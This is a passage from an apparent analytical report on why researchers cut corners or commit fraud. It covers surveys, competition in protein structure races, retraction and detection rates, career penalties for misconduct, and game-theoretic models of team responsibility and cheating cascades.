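There is some evidence that these beliefs affect conduct. In the Dutch survey, 51 per cent of respondents frequently engaged in at least one questionable practice. Those who rated their peers' adherence to norms one standard deviation above average had 9 per cent lower odds of doing so, which would reduce the 51 per cent to about 49. A similar difference in their own commitment to the norms would reduce it to about 48. People more committed to the norms were also less likely to report fabrication or falsification, but there was no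 clear link between fraud and how they rated their peers.

This is roughly what we would expect if many people are conditional cooperators on small matters but hardly anyone is on fraud. The association is small, though, and causation may run the other way, since people who cut corners have a motive to believe that everyone does.

The newest survey has better information on researchers' own values and goals than on their beliefs about others. Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, analysed answers that 3,050 researchers gave in late 2024. Respondents who cared more about examining every claim critically, or about judging claims without regard to who makes them, reported fewer questionable practices. Those who were in science for fame or for social and political goals reported more. All the respondents had volunteered for further research after an earlier survey on research integrity,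 so they probably cared about the subject more than most of their colleagues.

Telling researchers how their colleagues really behave could therefore make some of them more honest without changing any rewards, but much depends on which figure they hear. In Denmark, half of the respondents had recently added an undeserving author to a paper, but four in five of their recent papers had none. A researcher who stays honest only if she thinks at least half of her rivals are honest might stop after hearing the first figure but stay honest after hearing the second. A university that publicises the first figure to shock people into behaving better could end up with more guest authors.

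## Whether pressure to publish makes people cheat

Beliefs about colleagues may lead some researchers to cut corners. On the bolder trap and selection views, competition lowers research quality whatever researchers think of each other. Testing this requires a field where some projects are more competitive than others, and where it is possible to measure how well each project was carried out, apart from how interesting it was. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, comes close.

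### Races to solve proteins

A structural biologist typically grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and fits a model of the molecule to the resulting pattern. She then deposits the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, because most journals now require it. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the first structure released for each of 20,434 proteins in this archive.

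The archive scores every structure on how sharp the X-ray data are, how well the model predicts data the researcher set aside while fitting it, and how many of its bond angles are physically implausible. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one index. Because the archive calculates or checks the scores itself, researchers can't inflate them.

Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a team had already deposited its structure by the time a rival released the same or a very similar one. About 8 per cent of structures from ordinary laboratories were in such races. They also estimated each protein's "potential", the number of citations a biologist could expect based on facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discuss it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

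About 10 per cent of high-potential proteins were in races, compared with 6 per cent of low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential proteins two and a half months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

Important proteins could simply be harder to solve. To account for this, Hill and Stein also studied structural genomics groups, which had public money to solve a wide variety of proteins and less reason to care about being first. These groups supplied 4,219 of the structures in the sample. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other teams. The table shows what Hill and Stein's estimates imply for each kind of team.

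| Change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein | Career-driven teams | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

If important proteins are equally hard for both kinds of team, difficulty explains the 0.26 and competition explains the remaining 0.4. Hill and Stein think 0.4 is probably too low, since the genomics groups may also care a little about priority. It could be too high if the important proteins that genomics groups chose were easier than the ones other teams chose, though allowing for the size of the molecules hardly changes the estimate. The same laboratory heads did worse work on their high-potential projects than on their others, so careless people choosing famous proteins is not the whole explanation.

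The weakest part of the evidence is the direct comparison. Structures that were in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost identical. Hill and Stein's explanation is that researchers rush when they fear a rival, and they may fear one who doesn't exist or miss one who does. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more races because of their medical uses, and they are no more complex on average. The human structures were about 0.2 standard deviations worse in quality. If competition is the only reason for that gap, going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by about seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

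Part of the explanation may be that fear of competition varies much more than actual competition. In a survey, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project and estimate the chance that a rival was working on it. The average answer was 57 per cent for a project likely to reach a mid-ranking journal and 72 per cent for one likely to reach a top journal. This 15-point gap is about four times the gap in actual races between low- and high-potential proteins. Dividing the estimate of seven standard deviations by four gives a little under two, which is still large but no longer absurd. The correction is crude, and human proteins may still differ in some other way that affects quality.

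In an experiment within the survey, Hill and Stein told some participants, chosen at random, that they almost certainly had a rival, and others that they almost certainly had none. The 309 structural biologists who answered expected to need 11 months to finish with a rival and 17 months without. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, when they had a rival, but the score for checks fell by only 3.4 per cent. They may have planned to work longer hours instead, or they may not have wanted to admit that they would skip checks. Hill and Stein put the same questions to nearly 100,000 researchers in other fields, from ecology to social psychology. About 8 per cent answered, and the results were similar.

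Losing a race to publish harms researchers less than many of them seem to fear. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill and Stein found that the second team is nearly 20 per cent less likely to publish in a top journal and that its paper gets 21 per cent fewer citations. In Erren and colleagues' game, a researcher who waits while a rival publishes early gets only a quarter of the rival's payoff. If careers follow citations, losing a real race does less harm than losing in the game.

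Most of the damage to quality is also temporary, because other teams solve the structures of important proteins again. The first improved structure appears after three years on average, and Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Some teams would probably have repeated a structure anyway, so the lower estimate seems safer.

Structural biologists once had a custom for avoiding these races. When a group announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that group solve its structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and the supply of unsolved proteins shrank, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. The repeated-game view would predict roughly this, since a small field with plenty of work for everyone can enforce such a custom much more easily than a large one.

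### Haste in a laboratory game

Protein data can't show what the same people would have done without rivals. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) could control whether players had rivals. They gave 260 students at Arizona State University a screen of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue. A player could uncover tiles one at a time before guessing which colour was more common. A correct guess earned a point, worth 15 cents, and a wrong one lost a point.

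Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded moves of an earlier player, and scored nothing on any screen that player had already guessed correctly. This encourages haste. Let *p* be the chance that a player is right and *r* the chance that the rival is. Guessing first earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, while guessing second earns (1 − *r*)(2*p* − 1). If the rival is right 80 per cent of the time, a player who waits until she is 90 per cent sure and guesses second earns 0.16 points on average, while a player who guesses first when she is only 70 per cent sure earns 0.4.

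Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing and were right about 7 percentage points less often. In another version, players had to solve an arithmetic problem before each tile, so they could also beat a rival by doing sums faster. Players with a rival did the sums no faster, but they uncovered about three fewer tiles and again made more mistakes. This is evidence against the idea that competition mainly makes people work harder, although other experiments have found that it does, and these sums may have been too easy to show a difference.

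Tiokhin and Derex ran the experiment as a registered report, so *p*-hacking isn't a concern, but the game differed from real science in ways that matter. The students had no reputation to lose, and no later question depended on getting an earlier one right. However, they lost as much for a wrong answer as they earned for a right one, a harsher penalty than most published errors bring. They also had no way to cheat, since they could uncover too few tiles but couldn't claim to have seen tiles they hadn't.

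### Guest authors and padded references

Most evidence on conduct that people know to be improper comes from surveys. For *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (2017), Fong and Wilhite emailed more than 110,000 academics across 18 disciplines in the United States and received about 12,000 replies. Of those who replied, 35.5 per cent said they had added an author who contributed very little to a paper.

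Assistant professors, who usually don't have permanent posts, had 90 per cent higher odds of having done so than full professors. If 30 per cent of full professors had done it, for example, about 45 per cent of otherwise similar assistant professors would have. Research staff, whose jobs often depend on winning grants, had about twice the odds of full professors.

Bornmann and Osório cite this survey as showing that publication pressure induces manipulation. The pattern fits that idea, but junior academics also have less power. Asked for their main reason for adding an author, 28 per cent said the person ran the laboratory, 21 per cent said the person could influence their career, and 13 per cent said the person was their mentor. Far fewer said they were returning a favour or hoped that a famous name would help the paper. Most of these people seem more like the junior researchers in Shaw's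 authorship dilemma, who fear a powerful superior, than rivals trying to overtake each other. A famous name mattered much more in grant applications, where 61 per cent of those who had added someone gave it as their main reason, which looks more like the effect of competition.

Padded references are more clearly linked to competition, but the competition is between journals. An editor can raise a journal's impact factor by asking authors to cite the journal more. Fong and Wilhite found that 14 per cent of respondents had been asked to do this for reasons unrelated to their paper's content. Assistant professors had about 43 per cent higher odds of being asked than full professors. The requests were most common in business subjects such as marketing and finance, and rarest in mathematics and physics.

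A journal's rank depends on how its rivals do, so an editor who refuses to ask authors to cite the journal falls behind those who ask. If all of them ask, the ranking stays roughly the same and every reference list gets worse. In an earlier survey that Fong and Wilhite cite, more than half of the respondents said they would add needless citations before submitting to a journal known for demanding them. Over 90 per cent of Fong and Wilhite's own respondents thought such demands were inappropriate, so disapproval alone hasn't stopped the practice.

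Only about one person in ten replied to Fong and Wilhite, and people with a grievance may have been keener to reply. They also measured rank, not how much pressure anyone felt. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* reports a survey that did measure pressure. Among 244 researchers in Ethiopia, those under publication pressure had about three times the odds of admitting misconduct, though the margin of error runs from almost no difference to nearly ten times the odds. The other figures are puzzling too, since 41 per cent admitted fabrication or falsification but only 38 per cent admitted any form of misconduct. Researchers who have cheated also have a good reason to say that they were under pressure.

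### Evidence that pressure does not cause fraud

Studies that don't rely on researchers' self-reports suggest that pressure to publish doesn't make people cheat. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015) argued in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* that the belief that pressure threatens honesty had inspired major policies on very little evidence. They tested whether supposed risk factors predicted which papers journals had retracted, usually because of misconduct, and which they had merely corrected. Misconduct policies, academic culture and career stage affected integrity, but pressure to publish and gender did not.

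Retractions are better evidence about fraud than a survey in which people explain their own lapses. But a journal retracts a paper only after somebody finds the problem and somebody else acts on it. Suppose researchers in a high-pressure system fake 20 of every thousand papers and journals retract 10% of the fakes, while researchers in a relaxed system fake 10 of every thousand and journals retract 30%. The high-pressure system would have twice as much fraud but only two retractions per thousand papers, compared with three in the relaxed system.

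Career stage is also hard to separate from pressure, because researchers with short contracts and few papers are mostly young. If career stage predicts misconduct, part of the reason could be inexperience and part could be the insecurity that causes cheating according to the trap view.

Other researchers search papers for duplicated images, such as one photograph used to represent two different experiments, instead of relying on retractions. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct* cites estimates that 1 to 4 per cent of biomedical papers contain problematic images, at least some of them deliberate. *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* describes the wider evidence as ambiguous. Surveys support the idea that pressure increases misconduct, but analyses of the published literature have repeatedly failed to find the positive correlations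 it implies.

Findings on whether pressure to publish makes people cheat depend heavily on how analysts measure pressure. A scientist's paper count reflects how well she has coped with pressure as much as how strong it was. A scientist with two papers may feel far more pressure than one with forty.

Theorists don't agree either. Lambert and Degn (2026), in *Shaping the Field*, compared eight studies of pressure and misconduct that drew explicitly on theory. Four supported a causal link. Lacetera and Zirulia, whose model of fraud and checking is described earlier in this report, concluded that "publish or perish" might reduce fraud, because work that goes through publication gets more scrutiny from peers. Another pair argued that a firm answer would be premature, since how much pressure a person feels depends on personality as well as circumstances. Lambert and Degn conclude that the choice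 of theory affects the answer. That seems right, but the eight studies also didn't all test the same claim. One surveyed academics about what they thought caused misconduct, and another examined only the case of Diederik Stapel.

### Why pressure might cause haste but not fraud

Studies that find an effect of pressure to publish mostly measure haste and small favours, while those that find none mostly measure fraud. The findings are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, since pressure may affect these behaviours differently.

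Suppose a permanent post is worth 10 points. A researcher with weak prospects has a 10 per cent chance of getting it honestly and a 40 per cent chance with invented data if the fraud goes undetected. For a researcher with strong prospects, the chances are 60 and 70 per cent. One fabricator in five is caught before the decision and gets nothing. Cheating therefore raises the weak candidate's chance from 10 to 32 per cent, an expected gain of 2.2 points, but lowers the strong candidate's from 60 to 56 per cent, an expected loss of 0.4 points.

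If fiercer competition raises the value of the post from 10 points to 20, the weak candidate's gain from fraud doubles to 4.4 points and the strong candidate's loss doubles to 0.8. If either would lose 3 points to guilt by inventing data, the weak candidate stays honest when the post is worth 10 and cheats when it is worth 20. The strong candidate never cheats. Neither risks anything by hurrying, though, so if a hasty extra paper improves their chances, both have more reason to hurry as the post becomes more valuable.

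These numbers are made up, but they show how pressure could make a whole field hastier while tempting only a few people into fraud. Those few would be struggling researchers who feel little guilt, and a study that measured pressure by the length of publication lists would look for them among the wrong people. But if nobody were ever caught, the strong candidate would gain from fraud too, and more pressure would tempt everyone.

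Gall and Maniadis's 2018 model predicts nearly the opposite, that higher rewards increase severe misconduct and reduce the mild kind. The protein evidence doesn't refute the model, because a blurry structure is poor work rather than misconduct, but it does suggest that researchers first respond to competition by saving time.

### Cash bonuses and quotas

The races in structural biology reward whoever comes first, while cash bonuses and publication quotas reward the number of papers. Bonuses and quotas probably also work differently from each other.

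A bonus for each paper raises the extra credit for a second paper, which was zero in the weak scenario in the earlier breakdown of Erren and colleagues' game. If a university pays a bonus worth 1 point per paper, a researcher who publishes an early version and then a correction collects one more bonus than a researcher who waits. Her advantage from rushing doubles from 1 point to 2, whatever her rival does. Both researchers are now as well off when both rush as when both wait, so they no longer have a reason to want the race to stop. With any larger bonus, they would prefer it to continue. The race still harms their readers and whoever pays the bonus.

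A quota puts nearly all the pressure on people who are just short of it. Suppose a doctorate requires two papers. A student who already has two gains nothing towards the degree from a third, but a student with one paper and a failed experiment, a month before the deadline, could earn the degree by fabricating a second. Quotas could therefore cause fraud even where general pressure doesn't, and it would probably show up among researchers who only just met the requirement.

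China restricted cash bonuses for papers in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted laboratories in the same year, so simply comparing Chinese papers from before and after can't separate the effects of the two. Retractions often come years after publication, so any change in their number would appear slowly, and journals would still be withdrawing papers from the bonus years. A university that stops paying cash can also keep counting papers when it promotes people, and for a young researcher a promotion may be worth far more than the bonus was.

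## Whether cheats are caught and what it costs them

A researcher has a selfish reason not to invent a result, however tempting, if the risk to her future is large enough. In Chakraborty's game, colleagues can deter a researcher with a secure career (a discount factor of 0.9) if they notice 11 per cent of cheating and respond by rushing too, or if they notice 4 per cent and drive her out of the field. These are chances of detection per round, so comparing them with real detection rates requires deciding how long a round lasts.

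The simplest choice is a year in which she writes one paper that she could fake. A discount factor of 0.9 then means she can expect about ten more years in the field, counting this one. The 11 or 4 per cent should be compared with the chance that somebody ever exposes this year's fake. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, followed 10.5 million biomedical papers published from 2015 to 2023. Journals retracted 4,323 of them between February 2024 and October 2026, or about 0.015 per cent a year, but that is a very different figure from the chance of exposing a fake, because most of the papers were presumably honest.

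A longer round wouldn't make cheating look any riskier. If a round lasted three years and a researcher faked a paper in each, her colleagues would have three chances to catch her, but she would also gain from three fake papers.

### How many fakes journals retract

Nobody knows how many papers contain invented data, but image checks give a rough figure for biomedicine. According to *How to fight fake papers*, Elisabeth Bik, Casadevall and Fang examined the images in more than 20,000 papers from 40 journals by eye, and found at least one problematic figure in 3.8 per cent of the papers. Slides published by the US National Academies report that the same study found signs of deliberate manipulation in at least half of these, or about 1.9 per cent of all the papers examined.

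*Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) reports a retraction rate of 11.82 per 10,000 across nearly 42 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024, and 14.65 per 10,000 in the clinical and life sciences. The National Academies slides attribute two-thirds of retractions to misconduct, which would be about 10 per 10,000 in those fields. If 190 papers in every 10,000 contain manipulated images and journals retract 10 for misconduct, the detection rate is about 5 per cent.

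The detection rate is probably lower for invented data, because misconduct also includes plagiarism and faked peer reviews. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions, and the notices cited concerns about data in only 25.5 per cent of them. If that share also holds in the life sciences, the detection rate for fabrication is about 2 per cent. These estimates may be too low, because journals will retract more of the recent papers in time, and some manipulated images only tidy up a real result. The true rate could easily lie outside the range of 2 to 5 per cent, but 11 per cent is more than twice the upper figure.

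Detection also depends on whether a publisher looks. Oppenlaender found 4 retractions per 10,000 papers at Elsevier and 320 at Hindawi, where investigations began after Wiley, a larger publisher, bought it. Elsevier's own journal *Heliyon* had 24 retractions in 2024, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, and 612 retraction notices in 2025. Retraction Watch, a website that catalogues retractions, reports in its *Weekend reads* digest (2026) that the journal had carried out an internal audit. The papers were just as unreliable before anyone audited them. But mass retractions mostly involve papers produced in bulk, and a single fake from a respected laboratory is much harder to recognise.

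### How fakes come to light

Peer review stops few cheats. The roughly 800 papers with problematic images in Bik's study had all passed it, although Desmond notes that reviewers can sometimes detect manipulated images.

Specialist checks before publication can work better. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* describes how Jana Christopher, who worked for the publisher FEBS Press, noticed in 2018 that images of proteins in unrelated submissions had identical backgrounds. FEBS Press rejected all of these manuscripts. But a rejected author loses little, since editors at other journals don't normally hear about the rejection and she can submit the paper again.

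Replication is slow and isn't aimed at fraud. Desmond cites Dutch guidelines that give priority to replicating findings with a major impact on scientific knowledge, so a fabricator is safer working on minor questions. Even prominent fraud can go undetected for years. In *Asymmetries in research misconduct in collaborations*, the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a 2012 psychology paper that one of its authors was still promoting on the radio years later. A report of failed replications appeared in 2020, and evidence that some of the original data were fraudulent emerged only in 2021.

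Automated screening has had limited success. Mohasel Arjomandi tested a common method, which flags papers that cite retracted work. Journals later retracted 0.27 per cent of papers with one such reference, compared with 0.035 per cent of papers with none. But of all the papers they retracted, 84 per cent cited no retracted work, and they retracted only 9 of the 1,000 papers the method ranked most suspicious. Some of the other 991 may be fakes that nobody has investigated, so the method may work better than it appears to.

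Volunteer investigators, often called sleuths, find many cases that editors miss, but journals don't always retract the papers they flag. By March 2021, Bik and other investigators had listed more than 1,300 papers that they suspected came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, and journals had retracted 370 of them, or 28 per cent. A later, larger analysis, covered by Retraction Watch in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like 'emptying an overflowing bathtub'*, put the figure at 28.7 per cent and projected that journals would eventually retract only about a quarter. Some of the suspected papers may be genuine, but journals have probably left many fakes unretracted after somebody pointed them out.

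Retractions also take time. Among the publishers Oppenlaender studied, the median delay after publication ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society that mostly retracted conference papers, to 4.3 years at PLoS. At Elsevier it was about a year and a half. These medians understate the delay because they leave out fakes that journals haven't yet retracted. In April 2026, Retraction Watch told a committee of the US Congress that the rising number of retractions is a sign of progress, but that retractions "still take too long".

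### Offences that hardly anyone punishes

These estimates are for fraud. Researchers who engage in questionable practices face almost no threat of retraction. In the Danish survey, about one in five of the respondents' recent papers had an undeserving author. Journals retract about 0.12 per cent of all papers, so even if every retraction were for undeserved authorship, about 99.4 per cent of the papers with an undeserving author would not be retracted.

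*Retraction data are still useless* (2026) compares a current retraction rate of about 0.2 per cent with estimates that 40 to 80 per cent of the remaining literature is unreliable. Much of the unreliable work results from small samples or bad luck, and nobody should lose a career over it. But some of it is *p*-hacked, and readers can rarely distinguish those papers from the honest failures.

More detection wouldn't help much unless being caught also carried a meaningful penalty. Suppose a researcher pads her publication list and, once colleagues notice, loses 0.1 points in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are equivalent to losing 0.9 points today, while the padding gains her 1 point. She would pad her list even if she were certain to be caught.

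### What a retraction does to a career

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared 376 medical school faculty in the United States who had a paper retracted with 759 faculty who had published in the same issues of the same journals. They measured the damage to scientists' reputations by counting citations to papers the scientists had published before the retraction on other topics. Citations fell by about 10 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the loss grew over time. The fall was 17.6 per cent when the retraction was for misconduct and 8.2 per cent when it was for an honest mistake.

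A researcher who had been getting 3 points a round would lose about half a point if her whole reward fell by 17.6 per cent. The table shows the detection rate needed to deter her, assuming a discount factor of 0.9, one-year rounds and the delays that Oppenlaender found at Elsevier and PLoS.

| What exposure costs each year | Immediate exposure | After 1.5 years | After 4.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
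| 3 points (she has to leave) | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 1 point | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| Half a point | 21% | 25% | 33% |

Lost citations are only part of the penalty. Charles Glueck, a leading researcher on cholesterol and heart disease, had 200 publications when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) censured him for serious misconduct in 1987. He had to resign from the University of Cincinnati and never received NIH funding again, but another Cincinnati hospital hired him as a medical director, and he was still publishing in 2014. Scott Reuben, who faked clinical trials of painkillers, went to prison for six months. In 2026, the US Office of Research Integrity barred a former Rice University scientist for 15 years, according to Retraction Watch. Such cases are rare. The office announced only two findings of misconduct in 2025, according to The Scientist.

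The average of 17.6 per cent probably understates what a known culprit loses. Only 24 of the 376 scientists were clearly blamed in the public record, so most of the others may have suffered for a co-author's actions.

Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, studied about 14,500 authors of papers retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding mass retractions and authors with several retractions. Many were still publishing, but of those who had stopped, 45.9 per cent did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. The researchers also matched 2,743 retracted authors with similar scientists who had no retraction, and the retracted authors stopped publishing earlier. Departures around the time of the retraction were more common when the cause was misconduct or plagiarism than when it was a mistake.

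Collaborators don't seem to have shunned the authors who stayed. Over the next five years, these authors kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones than similar scientists without a retraction, although the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. This was also true in misconduct cases. It is only moderate evidence against Bornmann and Osório's expectation that others stop inviting a cheat to collaborate, because the sample includes innocent co-authors and the culprits may have been among those who left. Many colleagues may also never have heard about the retractions, since three-quarters of the retracted papers received no online attention from six months before the retraction to six months after.

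If half of exposed fabricators have to leave and the other half lose half a point a year, the average loss is 1.75 points. With a delay of a year and a half, colleagues would have to expose about 7 per cent of fakes to deter a researcher with a secure career, but the estimated rate is 2 to 5 per cent. If these guesses are roughly right, fear of exposure alone can't explain why most researchers don't invent data.

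### Eminent professors and junior co-authors

Azoulay and colleagues found that eminent scientists, those in the top quarter for citations, lost more than others after retractions for misconduct but not for mistakes, though the difference in misconduct cases is statistically uncertain. They suggest that colleagues use a retraction to revise their opinion of an author's reliability.

Suppose colleagues think an eminent professor is 90 per cent likely to be reliable and a less well-known one 50 per cent. If unreliable scientists are four times as likely as reliable ones to have a given kind of retraction, one such retraction lowers the eminent professor's figure to 69 per cent and the less well-known professor's to 20, a larger drop for the latter. If unreliable scientists are a hundred times as likely to have one, as might be true of retractions for fraud, the figures fall to 8 and 1 per cent,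 and the eminent professor's drop is much larger because her figure started higher.

Jin and colleagues (2017), whose work Azoulay and colleagues discuss, compared senior and junior coauthors on the same retracted paper. The senior authors escaped mostly unscathed, while their junior collaborators often suffered severely, and some careers ended. This is compatible with the previous finding, which came from comparing professors on different papers. The example above may also explain why juniors suffer. Readers who don't know which author was responsible have only weak evidence against each of them, and weak evidence does the most damage to somebody whose reputation is still unsettled.

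Memon and colleagues also found that authors were much more likely to leave publishing if the retraction came within three years of their first paper. A young author may therefore lose her career over data she never touched, while a fabricator with many sound papers may lose a fifth of his citations.

### What accusers risk

A cheat's own students and colleagues are often best placed to expose a fake, but *Integrity and trust in anesthesiology research* notes that many hesitate because they fear retaliation. Gelman describes this as a game between a senior researcher with a secure job and a junior researcher without one. In his experience, the threat of exposure usually doesn't restrain the senior researcher, who has more to lose if the junior speaks out, because universities seldom bring down a prominent professor and both players know it.

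Gelman was once in the junior position himself, when a senior colleague took credit for projects Gelman had worked hard on. Speaking out could have won him the credit, but he kept quiet because he thought a prominent enemy and a reputation as a troublemaker would be worse than losing it. He recalls watching the colleague realize that Gelman would stay silent.

Gwern, a commenter on Gelman's post, argues that accusers lose even when they are proved right. Dishonest professors avoid them, honest ones wonder whether they will be accused next, and an accusation doesn't count as a publication. A student who would get 3 points by keeping quiet and 1 by successfully exposing her supervisor has no reason to carry out a threat to expose him, so he can ignore it. Another commenter suggests copying the American law that gives people who expose fraud by government contractors a share of the money recovered.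 A reward worth more than 2 points would make this student's threat believable, but it would also tempt people to make weak accusations.

These are anecdotes and arguments, so they don't show how often accusers suffer. Outsiders face a different risk, because the people they criticise may sue them. Retraction Watch reported that a Swiss court cleared a sleuth of defamation in 2026 and awarded him his legal costs, though he still had to defend himself in court.

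### Holding the whole team responsible

Universities could rely less on accusers if co-authors had a reason to check each other's work before publication. *Optimal Culpability in Research Teams* (Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas, 2024) models a junior researcher who can fake results and a senior one who can't. The senior researcher can let the project go ahead, abandon it, or spend resources on an imperfect check and abandon it if the check suggests fraud. The paper assumes that no penalty on the junior researcher alone is heavy enough to deter him, because he has so little to lose.

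If universities punish only the person who cheated, the senior researcher never checks the junior one's work, and the junior one always cheats. Punishing co-authors who knew about the fraud doesn't change this, because a senior researcher who doesn't check can't know. She checks only if she will be punished for fraud whether or not she knew about it, either because the whole team is responsible or because she alone is, as the paper's guarantor.

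Suppose the senior researcher gains 0.4 points from an honest paper and loses 0.4 on average from a fake one, and neither she nor the junior researcher gains anything from an abandoned project. The junior researcher expects a fake paper to bring him two and a third times as much as an honest one. In the equilibrium that Dömötör and colleagues consider best, he fakes 30 per cent of projects. She checks two-thirds of all projects, and her checks are right nine times out of ten. Of every 100 projects, 65 become honest papers, 12 become fake ones, and she abandons the other 23, including about 5 honest ones.

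If the senior researcher loses 0.49 instead of 0.4 from a fake, the junior researcher fakes only a quarter of projects, leaving 71 honest papers and 10 fake ones. Punishing him less can also reduce the number of fakes. If a lighter penalty makes a fake worth four times as much to him as an honest paper, he still fakes 30 per cent of projects, but she now checks 86 per cent of them. That leaves 64 honest papers and 7 fake ones. Dömötör and colleagues find that it is best to punish only her when honest papers are worth enough to her.

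Jin and colleagues' findings suggest that juniors bear most of the actual penalties. In the model, a senior researcher who escapes punishment has no reason to check juniors' work. This fits the case of Rosalind Coleman, whose postdoc invented data that she had stopped checking, though she may have stopped simply because she trusted him.

Group responsibility has drawbacks that are missing from the model or mentioned only briefly. It would punish everyone who wrote the 2012 psychology paper, though all but one had nothing to do with the faked data. The model also assumes that investigators never mistake honest work for fraud. A second equilibrium always exists in which the senior researcher expects fraud and refuses to work with the junior one. If universities made the penalty very heavy, professors might avoid students they don't already know.

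The model also doesn't cover what happens after publication. Under group responsibility, a professor who discovered a fake a year later would be punished if she reported it, so the policy could make her more careful before publication but also more likely to hide a fake she finds afterwards. Universities could spare co-authors who report a fake before anyone else finds it. This would make it safer to come forward, but it would also give her less reason to check before publication, since she could check afterwards instead.

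## When some competitors do not share the goal

Penalties and guilt restrain people who would mind losing their place in a field or harming it. But honest researchers also have to compete for academic posts and promotions with people who only need papers on a CV and don't care whether those papers are true.

### What honest work is worth to each player

Suppose two researchers compete for one job, worth 1 point. If both are honest or both cheat, each has a 50% chance of getting it. If only one cheats, the cheat gets it. Mutual honesty is therefore better than mutual cheating only for a researcher who values what honest work produces, such as results she can build on.

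Let *g*, which stood for guilt in an earlier example, now be the number of points that each honest paper is worth to a researcher, whether she or her rival writes it. Cheating raises her chance of the job by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1 against an honest rival and from 0 to 0.5 against a cheat. She also loses the *g* points that her own honest paper would have given her. Her net gain from cheating is therefore 0.5 − *g*, whatever her rival does.

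| Value of an honest paper (*g*) | Cheating an honest rival (T) | Both honest (R) | Both cheat (P) | Honest against a cheat (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Pure contest |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Honesty is dominant |

When *g* is 0, the two researchers' payoffs always add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses. They would gain nothing by cooperating, even if they trusted each other completely. When *g* is 0.3, both cheat and get 0.5 each, though each would have got 1.1 if both had been honest. When *g* is above 0.5, each does best to be honest whatever the other does.

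When a researcher whose *g* is 0.6 competes with a rival whose *g* is 0, the rival cheats. She gets 0.6 points by staying honest and 0.5 by cheating too, so she stays honest and loses the job every time. She would get 1.7 points against a rival whose *g* was also 0.6. If her *g* were 0.3 and she faced the cheating rival, she would cheat too, and neither would produce an honest paper.

To have a reason not to cheat, a researcher has to value her own honest papers as well as her rivals'. If she cared only about theirs, cheating would gain her half a point however large *g* was.

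An honest researcher who keeps losing may stop competing. Bornmann and Osório describe a "discouragement effect" in competitions for grants and places in top journals, where less established researchers may reasonably decide not to enter because they expect to lose to famous rivals and can't recover the time they spend applying. Rivals who cheat could discourage honest researchers in the same way, and the field would then lose their papers.

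### How one more cheat can change a whole field

Many researchers are probably conditional cooperators, who stay honest as long as enough others do. In a hypothetical field of ten researchers, one cheats whatever the others do, and the other nine stay honest unless too many of their colleagues cheat. The least tolerant of the nine will accept one cheat, the next will accept two, and so on up to nine. Since there is only one cheat and all nine will accept at least one, they all stay honest.

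Then the most tolerant researcher retires, and a second committed cheat takes her post. The researcher who will put up with only one cheat now sees two, so he starts cheating. That makes three cheats, so the researcher who will put up with two starts cheating. This continues until all ten are cheating. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and an almost identical one doesn't.

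A small difference can also stop the chain reaction. If the researcher who tolerates two cheats tolerated three instead, only one person would follow the committed cheats, and the other seven would stay honest. Two fields with almost the same average attitudes could therefore end up with three cheats in one and ten in the other.

The reaction also depends on how much cheating people think there is. If researchers noticed only half of the cheats, adding a second committed cheat would change nothing. If they believed there were twice as many cheats as there were, one committed cheat would be enough to make the number grow from one to two, then four, eight and ten. Researchers do seem to judge their colleagues too harshly on everyday practices, so this is more worrying for guest authorship than for fraud.

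Some experimental evidence suggests that people cooperate less when others cheat. In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which contributions fell substantially as the number of defectors rose. It also cites a survey of medical residents in south-west China in 2022 and 2023, in which 46.7 per cent said they had bought or sold papers, let other people write papers for them, or written papers for others. Richardson and colleagues suggest that cheating may now be the norm for many junior doctors, which is what we would expect if some people's cheating had led others to cheat. But the residents could also have responded separately to the same promotion rules.

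The Dutch survey described earlier found only a small link between researchers' own conduct and their view of their peers, so chain reactions may be rare in ordinary university research. Cheats can also win a growing share of the funding without a chain reaction, as they do in the model by Grimes and colleagues. In that model, their share grows faster when the total budget shrinks, because more papers then compete for each grant.

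### Rivals who have nothing to lose

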